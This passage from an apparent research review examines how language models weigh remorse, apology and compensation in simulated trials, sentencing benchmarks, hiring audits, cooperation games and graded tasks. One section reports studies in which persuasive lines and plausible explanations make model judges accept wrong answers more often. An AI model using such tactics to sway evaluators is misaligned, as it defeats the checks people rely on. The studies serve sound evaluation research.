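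Wu also let GPT-5.4 decide how remorseful each defendant should be, rather than assigning remorse at random. The model presumably wrote more remorse where the defendant had plainly caused the harm, since a defendant who claims an alibi can hardly apologise for the crime. The remorse rating may therefore partly measure the type of case. A cleaner experiment would show the same jurors one statement with and without its apology.

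### When remorse comes with an emotional appeal

Wu also fitted a longer equation in which the effect of remorse depends on the other two measures. The coefficient for remorse alone was negative in 18 of the 20 models, significantly in 7. The coefficient for remorse multiplied by emotional appeal was positive in 17, significantly in 8. Wu concludes that remorse alone can backfire, but that it helps when it comes with an emotional appeal.

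"Isolated" is a slightly misleading word for this. In an equation with multiplied terms, the coefficient for remorse on its own describes a statement whose emotional rating is zero, and the lawyer's scale starts at 1. For a juror who neither matches nor clashes with the defendant, the effect of one more point of remorse is

$$\frac{\beta_q}{\sigma_q} + \frac{\beta_{pq}}{\sigma_{pq}} \times p$$

where each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. GPT-5.5's two coefficients are −2.97 and +4.69. Suppose the two ratings were unrelated and each averaged 3 with a standard deviation of 1, which would make $\sigma_{pq}$ about 4.4. One more point of remorse would then make GPT-5.5's verdict about 1.9 points harsher if the statement had an emotional rating of 1, and about 2.4 points more lenient if it had a rating of 5. At a rating of 3 it would make almost no difference.

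The spreads are invented, so those sizes shouldn't be taken literally, but the direction would still change under most plausible spreads. If the pattern is real, expressing regret hurts a defendant when she does it flatly and helps her when she does it movingly, which would disadvantage inarticulate defendants. But flat, remorseful statements may also come from cases with weaker defences, and the two explanations can't be distinguished using the equation.

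### Remorse while guilt is still open

The jurors' written reasons show how remorse could hurt a defendant. Many Grok and GPT jurors noted that the defendant felt regret and then treated it as an admission. A Claude Haiku 4.5 juror moved from not guilty to guilty in a bribery case partly because of the defendant's "own admission". These reasons are only a rough guide, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that had little to do with its verdict. Still, they fit the familiar problem that an apology before the verdict is also evidence of guilt.

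Wu's human participants reacted similarly to the models. Twelve Americans without legal training read 25 of the easier cases, chose a verdict, then read the statement and chose again. The statement's average effect on their verdicts was −0.29, near the middle of the models' range. It made 13% of the verdicts lighter and 17% heavier. Participants who chose a heavier verdict most often did so because they took remorse as evidence of guilt, and a few thought the statement sounded performative.

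Among these participants, a more remorseful statement was associated with a harsher verdict (a coefficient of −0.17) and a more emotional one with a more lenient verdict (+0.17). Both results were significant at the 5% level but not at 1%. Wu cites the human results as evidence that models reason much as people do. On remorse, though, they agree only with the results for Grok and a few GPT models, and are the opposite of those for DeepSeek and Gemini. A sample of twelve people is too small to show which models are more human-like. Each participant also judged the case twice in a row and so could see exactly what had changed, which the models could not.

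A harsher verdict after an apology may be justified. If a woman admits to a stabbing and apologises for it, she removes the defence that somebody else did it. A more lenient verdict because she is sorry would be harder to defend, unless her remorse is also evidence of her intent.

JuryBench therefore does not measure credit at sentencing. Measuring that would require cases in which guilt is settled and the model chooses the penalty.

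### A bail hearing with five levels of remorse

Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024), in *Automated Social Science*, had already varied remorse deliberately in a simulated bail hearing. They built a system that proposes hypotheses about a social situation and tests them on language models playing the people involved, using GPT-4 for every step. For the bail hearing, the only input was a sentence about a judge setting bail for a defendant who had committed $50,000 of tax fraud.

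The system chose the participants (a judge, a prosecutor, a defence attorney and the defendant) and three factors that might affect the bail: the defendant's prior convictions, the number of cases the judge had already heard that day, and the defendant's remorse. Remorse had five levels, from "no expressed remorse" to "extreme expressed remorse". It then ran the hearing with every combination of the three factors. Seven levels of convictions, seven of caseload and five of remorse make 245 hearings, though the paper gives the number as 243.

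| One step more of | Average change in bail | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | +$522 | $207 |
| Cases already heard that day | −$75 | $109 |
| Remorse | −$1,153 | $603 |

The average bail was $54,429. Going from no remorse to extreme remorse would lower it by about $4,600, or 8%. But the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the data are consistent with anything from a cut of about $2,300 per step in remorse to a very slight rise.

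Manning and colleagues write in their introduction that a remorseful defendant got lower bail but fared less well if his criminal history was extensive. In their results section, however, they write that it is unclear whether remorse affected bail. When they tested for interactions among remorse, criminal history and the judge's caseload, the interaction between remorse and criminal history wasn't significant. The only significant interaction was between remorse and caseload (p = 0.047), with remorse lowering bail more when the judge had heard more cases. This is weak evidence, because the result is close to the threshold and the equation included several interactions.

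Manning and colleagues also varied remorse indirectly, by telling GPT-4, which played the defendant, how much to express. They did not check whether "high" and "extreme" remorse sounded any different to the judge, which was GPT-4 too. Bail is also an odd test of credit for remorse, since its main purpose is to bring the defendant back for trial, and a judge could reasonably believe the apology completely without changing the amount.

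Manning and colleagues also described this experiment and three others to GPT-4 and asked it to predict the size of all twelve effects. It got the direction right for ten, but its predictions were on average 13 times too large, or 5 times too large without the worst prediction. Varying the remorse and looking at a model's decisions is therefore a better way to measure how much remorse matters than asking the model to estimate it.

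Nobody appears to have repeated the hearing with newer models, and other simulated trials have varied different factors. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, a 2024 paper, asked models to convict or acquit a person of an unspecified crime based only on a text by the accused, in either African American or standard American English. It did not include remorse, and a study of apologies would need to keep the defendant's way of speaking constant, or it could mistake a reaction to how she speaks for a reaction to what she regrets.

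In *AgenticSimLaw* (2026), models play a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and a judge who has to predict whether a young person will reoffend. In one sample debate about a 22-year-old with two prior arrests, the defence mentions his "strong potential for rehabilitation" in all three of its turns, although the case facts include no treatment, apology or repayment. Wu describes a similar problem in an earlier simulation, AgentsCourt, where defendants often had so little to argue that they just expressed deep regret for several rounds. When models write both the remorse and the verdict, researchers have to check whether the remorse has any basis in the case facts.

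### Sentencing with confession and repayment among the facts

Research on models and sentencing comes largely from China, where courts have published millions of judgments. In *Agents on the Bench* (2024), Jiang and Yang had model judges propose prison terms for real cases and then debate them, with one agent playing a professional judge and two playing lay judges. They chose prison terms because the law leaves room for discretion. For example, a less serious intentional homicide carries 3 to 10 years, and the court can consider mitigating circumstances. They measured how close the models came to the real sentence. Since each case appears in only one version, a good score can't show how many months a confession took off the sentence.

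In *ChJGBench*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the facts of 1,022 criminal cases and had them write the court's reasoning and judgment. One score measures whether the model's judgment correctly identifies that a defendant has a mitigating circumstance. These circumstances may include voluntary surrender, confession, remorse, restitution, compensation and the victim's forgiveness.

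Most of the models did this almost perfectly. Seven of the nine scored between 0.96 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect, while Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.88 and an older Chinese legal model 0.37. They did worse on the length of the punishment, where the best score was 0.79, for Gemini 3 Pro. For prison terms, the score is

$$1 - \frac{|\text{predicted} - \text{actual}|}{\text{the larger of the two}}$$

so a prediction of 9 months for an actual sentence of 12 gets 0.75, as does a prediction of 16.

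Neither score measures how much credit the models give. The mitigation score uses a single yes-or-no label for all of the circumstances, so a model that ignored remorse would lose no points whenever the defendant had also confessed. The length score treats a sentence that is too long the same as one that is too short. A model could recognise every confession and then give twice the usual reduction, or none. Hu and colleagues also warn that some of these public judgments may have been in the models' training data, in which case a model might partly be remembering the sentence.

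Separate credit would look more like the method in *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability*, by Jin, Zheng and Guo (2025), which uses a statistical model rather than a language model to predict sentences for bodily harm in Chinese courts. The model starts from a baseline term and adjusts it by a percentage for each relevant feature of the case. It then moves any result outside the legal range to the nearest limit.

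That last step can distort measurements of credit. Suppose the baseline is 40 months, the legal minimum is 36 months, a confession takes 10% off the baseline, and the victim's forgiveness takes off 20%. The confession alone brings the sentence to 36 months. Both together should bring it to 28, but the minimum keeps it at 36. A researcher who added forgiveness to a case with a confession would wrongly conclude that forgiveness had no effect. Using cases with sentences near the middle of the legal range would avoid this.

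No published study appears to vary confession, repayment or forgiveness one at a time in an otherwise identical case and compare the sentences that models give. *LEEC* (2023), a dataset of Chinese criminal judgments, could provide material for such a study because it has separate labels for whether the defendant confessed, pleaded guilty or surrendered voluntarily. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) reports that the dataset also marks the text in the judgment that triggered each label. A researcher could therefore remove the confession and ask a model for the prison term again.

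*LLMs on Trial* builds on those labels for a different purpose, which is to test whether models sentence fairly. Its 65 labels focus on things that shouldn't affect a sentence, such as the defendant's demographic background or the time and place of the crime. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) similarly tests whether models favour virtuous victims or prestigious people. It found that models favoured virtuous victims more than people do, but were less influenced by prestige.

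This focus probably explains the gap. A fairness test changes a detail that should be irrelevant and counts any change in the model's judgment as bias. Remorse and restitution are supposed to affect the judgment, so a change isn't an error, and there is no agreement on how large it should be. English courts, Chinese courts and moral philosophers would all give different answers. Even without an agreed answer, researchers can test whether a model gives the same credit for a confession in two similar cases.

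### Applicants who have served their sentence

Served punishment matters to more people in hiring than in any other setting. *Criminal Justice and Employment Discrimination* (Granik and Kulow, 2026) reports that one in three adults in the United States has some kind of criminal record that a routine background check may bring up, and that 60% of people who have been in prison are still unemployed a year after release. Audits of human employers have measured how much a conviction lowers an applicant's chances and how much a certificate of rehabilitation restores them.

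No published audit of language models appears to do either. The existing ones vary other details:

- *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gives models pairs of identical résumés with different names, and finds that the direction of racial bias reverses between model generations.
- Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. They suspect that later stages of training, meant to correct bias, are responsible.
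- *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) varies the evidence of an applicant's qualifications, the way the model has to give its decision, the order of the candidates and cues to their identity.

Two results from these studies suggest ways that adding a conviction to one of their designs could go wrong. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), the largest effect came from a candidate's position in the list. An audit that always put the applicant with a record second could mistake the effect of position for that of the record. And if racial bias can reverse from one generation of models to the next, a penalty for a conviction might too, so a result for one model would be weak evidence about its successor.

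Models can name rehabilitation as a relevant factor. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-4o was asked to predict whether someone charged with drug possession, with two prior convictions, would reoffend. GPT-4o said this was hard to predict without more context and listed rehabilitation efforts among the missing information. This is weak evidence that models give wrongdoers credit for rehabilitation, because a model may mention rehabilitation when information about it is missing and still give it little weight when it appears in an application.

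Automated tools already affect decisions about people with criminal records. In 2018, a fair housing group and Carmen Arroyo sued over CrimSAFE, a tenant-screening tool, alleging that it discriminated against people with criminal records and disproportionately affected Black and Latino applicants, according to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025). A language model that reads the whole application could in principle do better, because it can take into account that an applicant has completed a sentence, taken a training course or gone five years without an arrest. The audits that would show whether it does are missing.

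Time in prison also leaves a gap in a work history, and some models react to such gaps. New York University's *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* reports that gaps for maternity or paternity leave led to pronounced errors when researchers asked early versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude to match résumés to job categories, and that Claude did worst. An applicant who served 18 months might therefore be rated lower for the conviction, the gap, or both. To separate these effects, an audit would need to compare that applicant with one who has the same gap but no conviction, and with one who has the same conviction but hasn't finished the sentence.

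## Games: how model agents respond to apology and compensation

In a game, a model has to deal with the wrongdoer afterwards, which it never does when it only rates her or proposes a sentence. It must choose its next move after another player defects against it, and it loses points if it trusts an apology that turns out to be empty.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard game for studying how model agents respond to apology and compensation. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each then receives penalty points and wants as few as possible.

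| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 for you, 2 for the other | 10 for you, 0 for the other |
| You defect | 0 for you, 10 for the other | 6 for you, 6 for the other |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does (0 points rather than 2, or 6 rather than 10, where fewer is better). But if both defect, they get 6 points each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. The usual reason to cooperate is that the players will meet again, and cooperation now may bring cooperation later.

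Suppose one player defects while the other cooperates, and the defector then apologises. The wronged player has 10 points and must choose again. Cooperating risks another 10, so it is a stronger sign of renewed trust than a high score on a rating scale. The choice is still hypothetical, because the points are only numbers in a prompt.

### Four models after a one-sided defection

*From Apology to Action* reports 8,640 such games between copies of the same model: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Mistral Large 3. The researchers set the outcome of the opening round themselves and told both agents what it was, such as that one had defected and the other had cooperated. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and picked a reason from a list that included remorse and repairing trust. After seeing what the other had sent, each agent made a final choice.

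In 7,680 of the games, the agents also read about one earlier round and who had apologised after it. Another 960 games did not include that history, and in 480 of these an apologising agent could offer compensation. A third of the games used the penalties in the table, and the rest used harsher penalties for either mutual defection alone or both mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

The figures below cover games without compensation in which one agent had defected, the other had cooperated, and the defector apologised.

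| Model | Apologiser cooperated next | Wronged agent cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

Gemini agents that apologised almost always cooperated afterwards, but the copies they had wronged cooperated less than half the time. Claude agents were much less reliable about cooperating after they apologised, yet the copies they had wronged cooperated far more often than Gemini's did. So how readily a wronged agent cooperates doesn't reliably predict how well the apologiser will behave.

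A wronged Gemini agent that defects may still believe the apology. Suppose it thinks the apologiser will cooperate with probability $q$. With the penalties in the table, its expected penalty for the next round is

$$\text{cooperate: } 2q + 10(1-q) = 10 - 8q \qquad \text{defect: } 6(1-q) = 6 - 6q$$

Defecting earns $4 - 2q$ more points than cooperating, or about 3 points against an apologiser as unreliable as Mistral's and 2 against one as reliable as Gemini's. An agent that considered only the next round would defect even if it fully believed the apology. A wronged agent might also defect in retaliation. Its cooperation therefore reflects trust, forgiveness and patience together, and we can't separate them by observing a single choice.

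Mistral's wronged agents usually apologised too, although they had done nothing wrong. In the games without a history, they apologised every time. The researchers examined 30 of those games, and all 30 ended with both agents defecting despite their apologies.

### Whether the apology made the difference

To measure the effect of an apology, we need to compare games with and without one. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised after almost every one-sided defection, so we can't make that comparison for them. Claude sometimes did not apologise. Its wronged agents cooperated in 76% of games with an apology and 46% of games without one. Strang and colleagues found a similar gap in people, though their participants gave up nothing by forgiving.

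Claude chose when to apologise based partly on the history. It apologised in about 70% of games where both agents had apologised in the earlier round, but in only 23% of games where just the defector had. The wronged agent read the same history, which could have affected its choice independently of the apology.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose wronged agents ignore the new apology, and cooperate 80% of the time when both agents apologised earlier and 40% when only the defector did. Of 200 games, 100 of each kind, 93 would include a new apology. The wronged agent would cooperate in about 70% of those and about 51% of the other 107. The new apology would appear to raise cooperation by 19 percentage points even though it had no effect.

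The association was in the same direction in the games without a history, but only 30 of those games involved Claude after a one-sided defection.

When both agents had defected, Claude's agents cooperated more with a copy that had apologised than with one that hadn't (87% against 62%), while Mistral's cooperated less (50% against 76%). This is probably because the situations in which Mistral apologises are also the ones in which its copies tend to defect, rather than because the apologies themselves reduce cooperation.

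Pairing each model with itself makes this problem worse, because anything in the prompt that leads one copy to apologise and cooperate may lead the other to cooperate too. Self-pairing also leaves open whether a wronged Gemini agent is wary of every apology or only of the kind Gemini writes, and whether Claude would be as trusting with Mistral, whose apologisers defected about half the time. The researchers describe their results as associations. A direct test would preset the apology as well as the opening round, and compare how the wronged agent responds to the same record with and without the apology.

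### When the apologiser pays

In the compensation games, an apologising agent could take on some of the other agent's penalty points. After a one-sided defection the scores were 0 and 10, so taking on 5 points would make them equal. Each model played 30 of these games.

| Model | Apologisers who paid | Average payment | Wronged agent cooperated after a payment | Wronged agent cooperated after an apology alone |
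|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 | only one such game |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 6 of 14 | at least 9 of 16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 | no such games |

Gemini's results are the best evidence that payment can change the response. If payment made no difference, a split as lopsided as 8 of 8 against 4 of 22 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. Gemini's apologisers chose whether to pay, but they had no history to react to. The wronged agents' prompts differed only in the penalties, the messages and the payment, so fewer other explanations are possible than for Claude's apologies. The messages could still matter, since in one unpaid game the apologiser promised to cooperate but wrote that it couldn't take on extra penalty points, which may have sounded grudging.

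Payment made no visible difference to Mistral. Its wronged agents defected in 29 of 30 games after a payment, and in all 30 of the games described above that had neither payment nor history. Claude's wronged agents cooperated less after a payment, though the samples are small enough for that to be chance. GPT-5.5's cooperated in all 29 games with a payment, compared with 66% in the earlier experiment, but most of the earlier games included a history, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

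Payment was not a reliable sign that an apologiser would cooperate, though a costly apology is supposed to be one. Claude apologisers that paid cooperated in only 5 of 14 games, and Mistral apologisers that paid did so in 18 of 30. Gemini apologisers cooperated every time they paid, but also in all 22 games where they didn't. A wronged Gemini agent therefore couldn't use payment to predict what the apologiser would do, yet it responded very differently when the apologiser paid. Perhaps the payment worked by evening the score. The average payment was 5 points, exactly the amount needed to do that, and one apologiser wrote that it was sharing the penalty equally. Varying the payment at random between, say, 1, 5 and 9 points would help test this.

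Some of Claude's defections may have been mistakes. The prompts called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", and Claude sometimes mixed them up. In one game, the apologiser paid two points and proposed that both agents play Option A from then on to avoid losses. Both did, so both defected. Counting this as a rejected apology would be misleading, since the wronged agent did what the apologiser asked.

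Mistral's wronged agents look insincere in the results for a similar reason. They apologised and chose to compensate the agent that had exploited them, but they could not transfer anything because the rules capped a payment at the recipient's penalty, which was zero.

### Whether a defector can regain a good name

People who weren't wronged also have to decide how to treat a defector, often on reputation alone. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) studied how models assign reputations in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*. In each of their 43,200 prompts, a donor helps or refuses to help a recipient. Given its earlier opinion of the recipient as good or bad, the model judges whether the donor is now good or bad. The table shows how often six of the 21 models answered "good".

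| Model | Helped a good person | Refused a good person | Helped a bad person | Refused a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 15% | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 3% | 84% | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% |

All 21 models judged a donor who helped a good person to be good at least 85% of the time. The prompts left out the donor's own past, so someone who refused help yesterday and gives it today would regain a good name at once. This isn't evidence of forgiveness, because the models weren't told of any earlier refusal.

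The two columns about bad recipients are more informative about a defector's prospects. When GPT-4o is the judge, other people can usually refuse to help him without losing their own good reputations, so his bad reputation continues to hurt him. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually condemns the refusal, which gives people a reason to keep helping him. Under Llama 3.3 70B, people who help him usually get a bad reputation. This is especially hard on defectors who mostly deal with one another, because helping each other rarely earns them a good reputation.

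Changes to the prompt easily shifted these rules. The models were much less willing to excuse a refusal when the prompt described a concrete need, such as a recipient who needs money to eat, and what helping would cost. Telling Gemini 1.5 Pro that its opinion could affect other people's choices, and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, raised its approval of helping a bad person from 62% to 87% and cut its approval of refusing one from 70% to 44%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined to judge donors on so little information, particularly those who had refused to help, so its percentages cover only the cases it agreed to judge.

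Pires and colleagues also simulated populations of 100 that adopted each model's rule. When everyone shared the same opinions of each other, the most cooperation came from a strict rule like Llama 3.3 70B's, under which it is good to refuse help to people with bad reputations and bad to help them. When people formed their own opinions, cooperation under that rule collapsed because they disagreed about who deserved help. Rules like Claude 3.5 Haiku's, in which the recipient's reputation mostly doesn't matter, did moderately well in both settings.

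### Judging actors with a bad record

In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in a three-player game. Each player can pay into a pool that grows and is then shared equally, so a player who pays nothing still gets a share. The researchers told the models whether each player, including the player being judged, already had a good or bad reputation. They then asked whether that player's action was acceptable, and repeated each question 50 times.

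With only basic instructions, both models tended to approve of contributing and disapprove of withholding, almost regardless of anyone's reputation. Wei and colleagues treat approval as a good reputation, so a player with a bad reputation could restore it with one contribution. The instructions told the models to consider how the actor's reputation shapes expectations, so they hadn't simply overlooked it. But they were asked to judge the action, and as with the ratings of remorseful acts, a model could approve of a known cheat's contribution and still not trust him afterwards.

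Wei and colleagues call the models "overly forgiving" because they disapprove when people protect themselves by withholding contributions, not because they let defectors recover too quickly. Their mathematical analysis finds that cooperation is most stable when players contribute if both partners are good, and good players withhold if exactly one partner is bad. Even after the researchers explained to the models why withholding can be justified, the models approved of withholding when one partner was bad in only a minority of runs.

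Wei and colleagues recommend giving people with bad reputations a fair second chance because populations can get stuck with almost everyone in bad standing. This can happen under 12 of the 128 most successful combinations of a rule for judging and a strategy for playing. Under the strictest of these, a player in bad standing can recover only by contributing when both partners are good. If 90% of the population is good, both partners are good in about 81% of groups (0.9 × 0.9). If only 10% is good, this falls to 1%, and hardly anyone recovers.

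Neither study includes an apology, a repayment to the victim or a penalty. They show how models respond to better conduct, which apologies often promise. We can't tell from either study whether an apology would help a defector regain his reputation faster, or whether good conduct would restore it more slowly after a worse offence.

### Paying to punish

A wronged agent that defects also saves itself points, so its choice doesn't show how inclined it is to punish. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) removed that incentive by giving the choice to an onlooker who gains no points by punishing. One player divides 30 points with another, either equally or by keeping up to 20. The onlooker has 10 points and can wipe out the divider's earnings by giving up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round.

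One study compared 1,017 adults with the same number of agents from each of GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. In each round, people and agents reported how positive or negative they felt about the division before deciding whether to punish.

All four models punished more than people did. People punished more often as the split became more unequal and less often as the cost of punishing rose. The models' punishment jumped when the split went from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high. The cost of punishing generally affected them less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when the cost was higher.

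In three of the models, punishment was also more closely tied to reported feelings than in people. With the price held constant, the correlation between positive feeling and punishment was −.73 for o3-mini, −.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −.44 for DeepSeek-V3, against −.19 for people and −.10 for GPT-3.5. Some of this could come from the prompts, which gave each agent the age, gender and questionnaire scores of one human participant, including scores for emotional reactivity and sensitivity to injustice. An agent told that it is very sensitive to injustice may report strong feelings and punish often simply because both fit the description.

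Liu and colleagues also compared rounds in which they asked about feelings with rounds in which they didn't. People punished more when asked, and the increase was larger in every model except o3-mini, where it was about the same as in people. They take this as evidence that emotion drives the models' decisions, but it shows only that being asked about emotion changes those decisions. The question itself may suggest that outrage is the appropriate response. To check whether any extra question would have the same effect, they gave some people arithmetic problems instead. The problems had no effect, but they report that result only for people.

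None of the dividers apologised or gave anything back, so the effect of cues that reduce anger can only be inferred. If a model's reported anger drives its punishment, an apology that lowers the anger should also lower the punishment, perhaps by more than it does in people. But the sharp jump at 16–14 suggests that an apology might not have this effect. A model that punishes nearly every unequal split may keep punishing after an apology, because the split is still unequal.

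In people, restitution reduced anger more than an apology did, but the same jump suggests that partial restitution would barely reduce these models' punishment until the split was equal. If a divider who had taken 20 of the 30 points gave back 4, the split would be 16–14, and the models would probably punish him almost as often as before. If he gave back 5, they would have little reason to punish him at all. An experiment could test this by varying the amount returned, with and without an apology. It should also vary whether the model is asked to report its feelings first, because Liu and colleagues' results suggest that asking could make the punishment harsher.

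## Persuasion tests: whether an empty apology earns credit from a model

In the games, an agent that trusted an empty apology lost points. A model that reads a letter and recommends a penalty loses nothing if the letter fools it, while the wrongdoer gets a lighter penalty. An apology games a model judge if it makes the judge more lenient although the sender gives up nothing, repairs nothing and reveals nothing about whether she has reformed. If $L$ is the judge's leniency, that means

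$$L(\text{with apology}) > L(\text{without}) \quad \text{although} \quad P(\text{apology} \mid \text{reformed}) = P(\text{apology} \mid \text{unreformed})$$

An empty apology is no evidence of reform. The comparison case should not mention apologies, so that a stated refusal to apologize doesn't inflate the difference between the model's judgments.

Some empty apologies are easier for a judge to detect than others. The case file shows that an apology was performative if the employee with the taxi receipts kept filing false claims afterwards, and a judge can recognize a self-serving letter from its text. A model that gives either one full credit has failed to use evidence it was given. A letter that a chatbot wrote for the employee may show no sign of emptiness, and it may not be empty, since she could mean every word. A model that gives this letter full credit has at most put too much weight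 on good wording.

### Appeals to pity in mathematics marking

No published experiment appears to have measured how much credit a model judge gives an apology that the facts of the case show to be empty. The closest evidence comes from a study of models grading math solutions. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 14 models score wrong solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an added line of persuasion. GPT-4o wrote the solutions, with deliberate errors, to problems from six benchmarks.

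The table covers the four judges in the paper's main results (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5), for a total of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark. The last column averages all 24 published changes, including the decreases.

| Technique | What the added line does | Score rose, out of 24 | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Appeals to the judge's past marking | 22 | +3.2% |
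| Reciprocity | Stresses effort and asks for fairness in return | 23 | +2.2% |
| Identity | Claims that approval suits the judge's role | 20 | +1.8% |
| Authority | Claims that an expert checked the work | 18 | +1.5% |
| Flattery | Praises the judge | 16 | +0.4% |
| Majority | Claims that most people agree | 11 | −0.7% |
| Pity | Concedes flaws and pleads effort or hardship | 7 | −1.0% |

All 14 judges gave higher scores after at least some of these lines, but pity, the technique closest to an apology, usually backfired in the main results. It raised the score in 40 of 84 combinations of judge and benchmark. Three judges never gave a higher score after it, while two small Llama models did so on all six benchmarks. In a separate test, Qwen 2.5 14B compared pairs of solutions, and adding pity to one of them barely changed its share of wins (35.5% against 36%).

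Most of these changes are a few hundredths of a point on a five-point scale, and the tables give no margins of error, so a rise or fall of under 1% may be due to chance. The judge models are also old by now.

The pity lines may have done badly because they admit that the solution has flaws. A marker looking for mistakes can reasonably take that as a hint that some exist, much as simulated jurors took remorse as an admission of guilt. The reciprocity lines also stress how hard the writer worked, but they admit nothing, and they nearly always raised the score. If this explanation is right, the result offers little reassurance about apologies at sentencing, where guilt is already settled and an admission reveals less.

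### Plausible explanations

Self-serving apologies usually include an explanation as well as a plea. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on 14 newer models that can read images. Each model was given an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and had to judge whether the answer was right. The 180 questions involved medical images, charts and pictures that tend to mislead models. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers, 96 of which were wrong, and explanations supporting them.

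| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The explanations made judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, and Cai and colleagues found no clear change in how well the judges told them apart. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so anyone checking only accuracy would hardly notice that the judges were catching far fewer errors.

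Generic text that resembled an explanation moved judges slightly towards rejection, and an explanation borrowed from a different question moved them much further. Text that fitted the particular answer helped. Deliberate persuasion added nothing on average to a plain justification, and across 41 persuasion techniques, more rhetorical arguments were no more effective. By analogy, a model might give little credit for a stock "sorry for any inconvenience" but a lot for a calm, specific account of the taxi receipts, which a filter for manipulative language would miss.

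The open models were much easier to sway than the closed ones. Seeing an explanation lowered their rate of rejecting wrong answers by about 20 percentage points, compared with 4 to 13 points for four of the six closed models. The rate rose for the other two, by 2 to 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 6 to 11 points for GPT-5.6 Luna.

### From wrong answers to wrongdoers

Pleading doesn't make a wrong solution right, so a model that raises the mark because of it has made a mistake. But remorse can be a good reason to punish someone less or trust her sooner, so a lighter penalty after an apology doesn't show that the model has made an error.

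To find an error, a researcher could keep the letter the same and change the facts around it. In one file, the employee stops making false claims and hands over receipts that nobody had found. In another, she files a new false claim a week after writing. Each file also needs a version without the letter. Suppose a model proposes these suspensions:

| | Without the letter | With the letter |
|---|---|---|
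| She stopped and handed over receipts | 10 weeks | 7 weeks |
| She filed another false claim | 14 weeks | 11 weeks |

This imaginary model punishes the worse conduct more, as it should. But the apology letter shortens the punishment by three weeks in both files, even though the second file shows that the apology is empty. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern with explanations, which made judges more lenient without making them more discerning. The model would be using the apology sensibly if the letter shortened the punishment only in the first file.

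The mathematics results could understate the risk, because a marker can check the working but nobody can check whether a wrongdoer feels remorse. They could also overstate it, because a model judging a wrongdoer may discount what she writes as a predictable plea for leniency, while a model marking algebra has no particular reason to discount what a student writes.

### Whether models can detect insincerity

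No published study appears to have tested whether models can tell sincere apologies from insincere ones. To test this, researchers would need to know which apologies were sincere, and they can't observe that directly. They could use later conduct as a rough guide, or ask people to write one apology for something they regret and another for something they don't.

In the parole study, GPT-4.1 and human readers agreed about which candidates sounded remorseful. But both read the same transcripts, so their agreement shows only that they respond to similar words.

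A model may also be told to judge whether remorse is sincere when nobody has tested whether it can. In *An LLM's Apology* (2025), a model graded people's excuses for cancelling plans. Under its instructions, only messages with "genuine remorse" could earn high kindness scores, and messages without a clear apology could score no more than 40%. The grader saw only the message, so it could reward apparent remorse but could not confirm that it was real. It was also told to give a low "humanity" score to any message it suspected a machine had helped to write, which would penalise a sincere person who had asked for that help.

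### Apologies that a chatbot wrote

People think less of an apology when they know AI helped write it. In *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, Glikson and Asscher (2023) report three studies of a workplace conflict in which such apologies seemed less authentic and earned less forgiveness. Admitting the use of AI did not help. Apologies written with only one of the three available tools were not judged more negatively. In *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, Collins describes six studies with nearly 4,000 British participants, who judged people most harshly for using AI on apologies, love letters and wedding vows.

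The penalty might mean that AI use makes someone look cold, or only that her message reveals less about her. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tried to separate these in two studies with 399 participants. In the first, participants read an apology or an accusation from a friend called John, with or without a label stating that AI had helped to write parts of it. ChatGPT had written all the messages, so only the label differed. Participants rated how likely a warm person, and then a cold person, would be to write this way. The researchers then calculated

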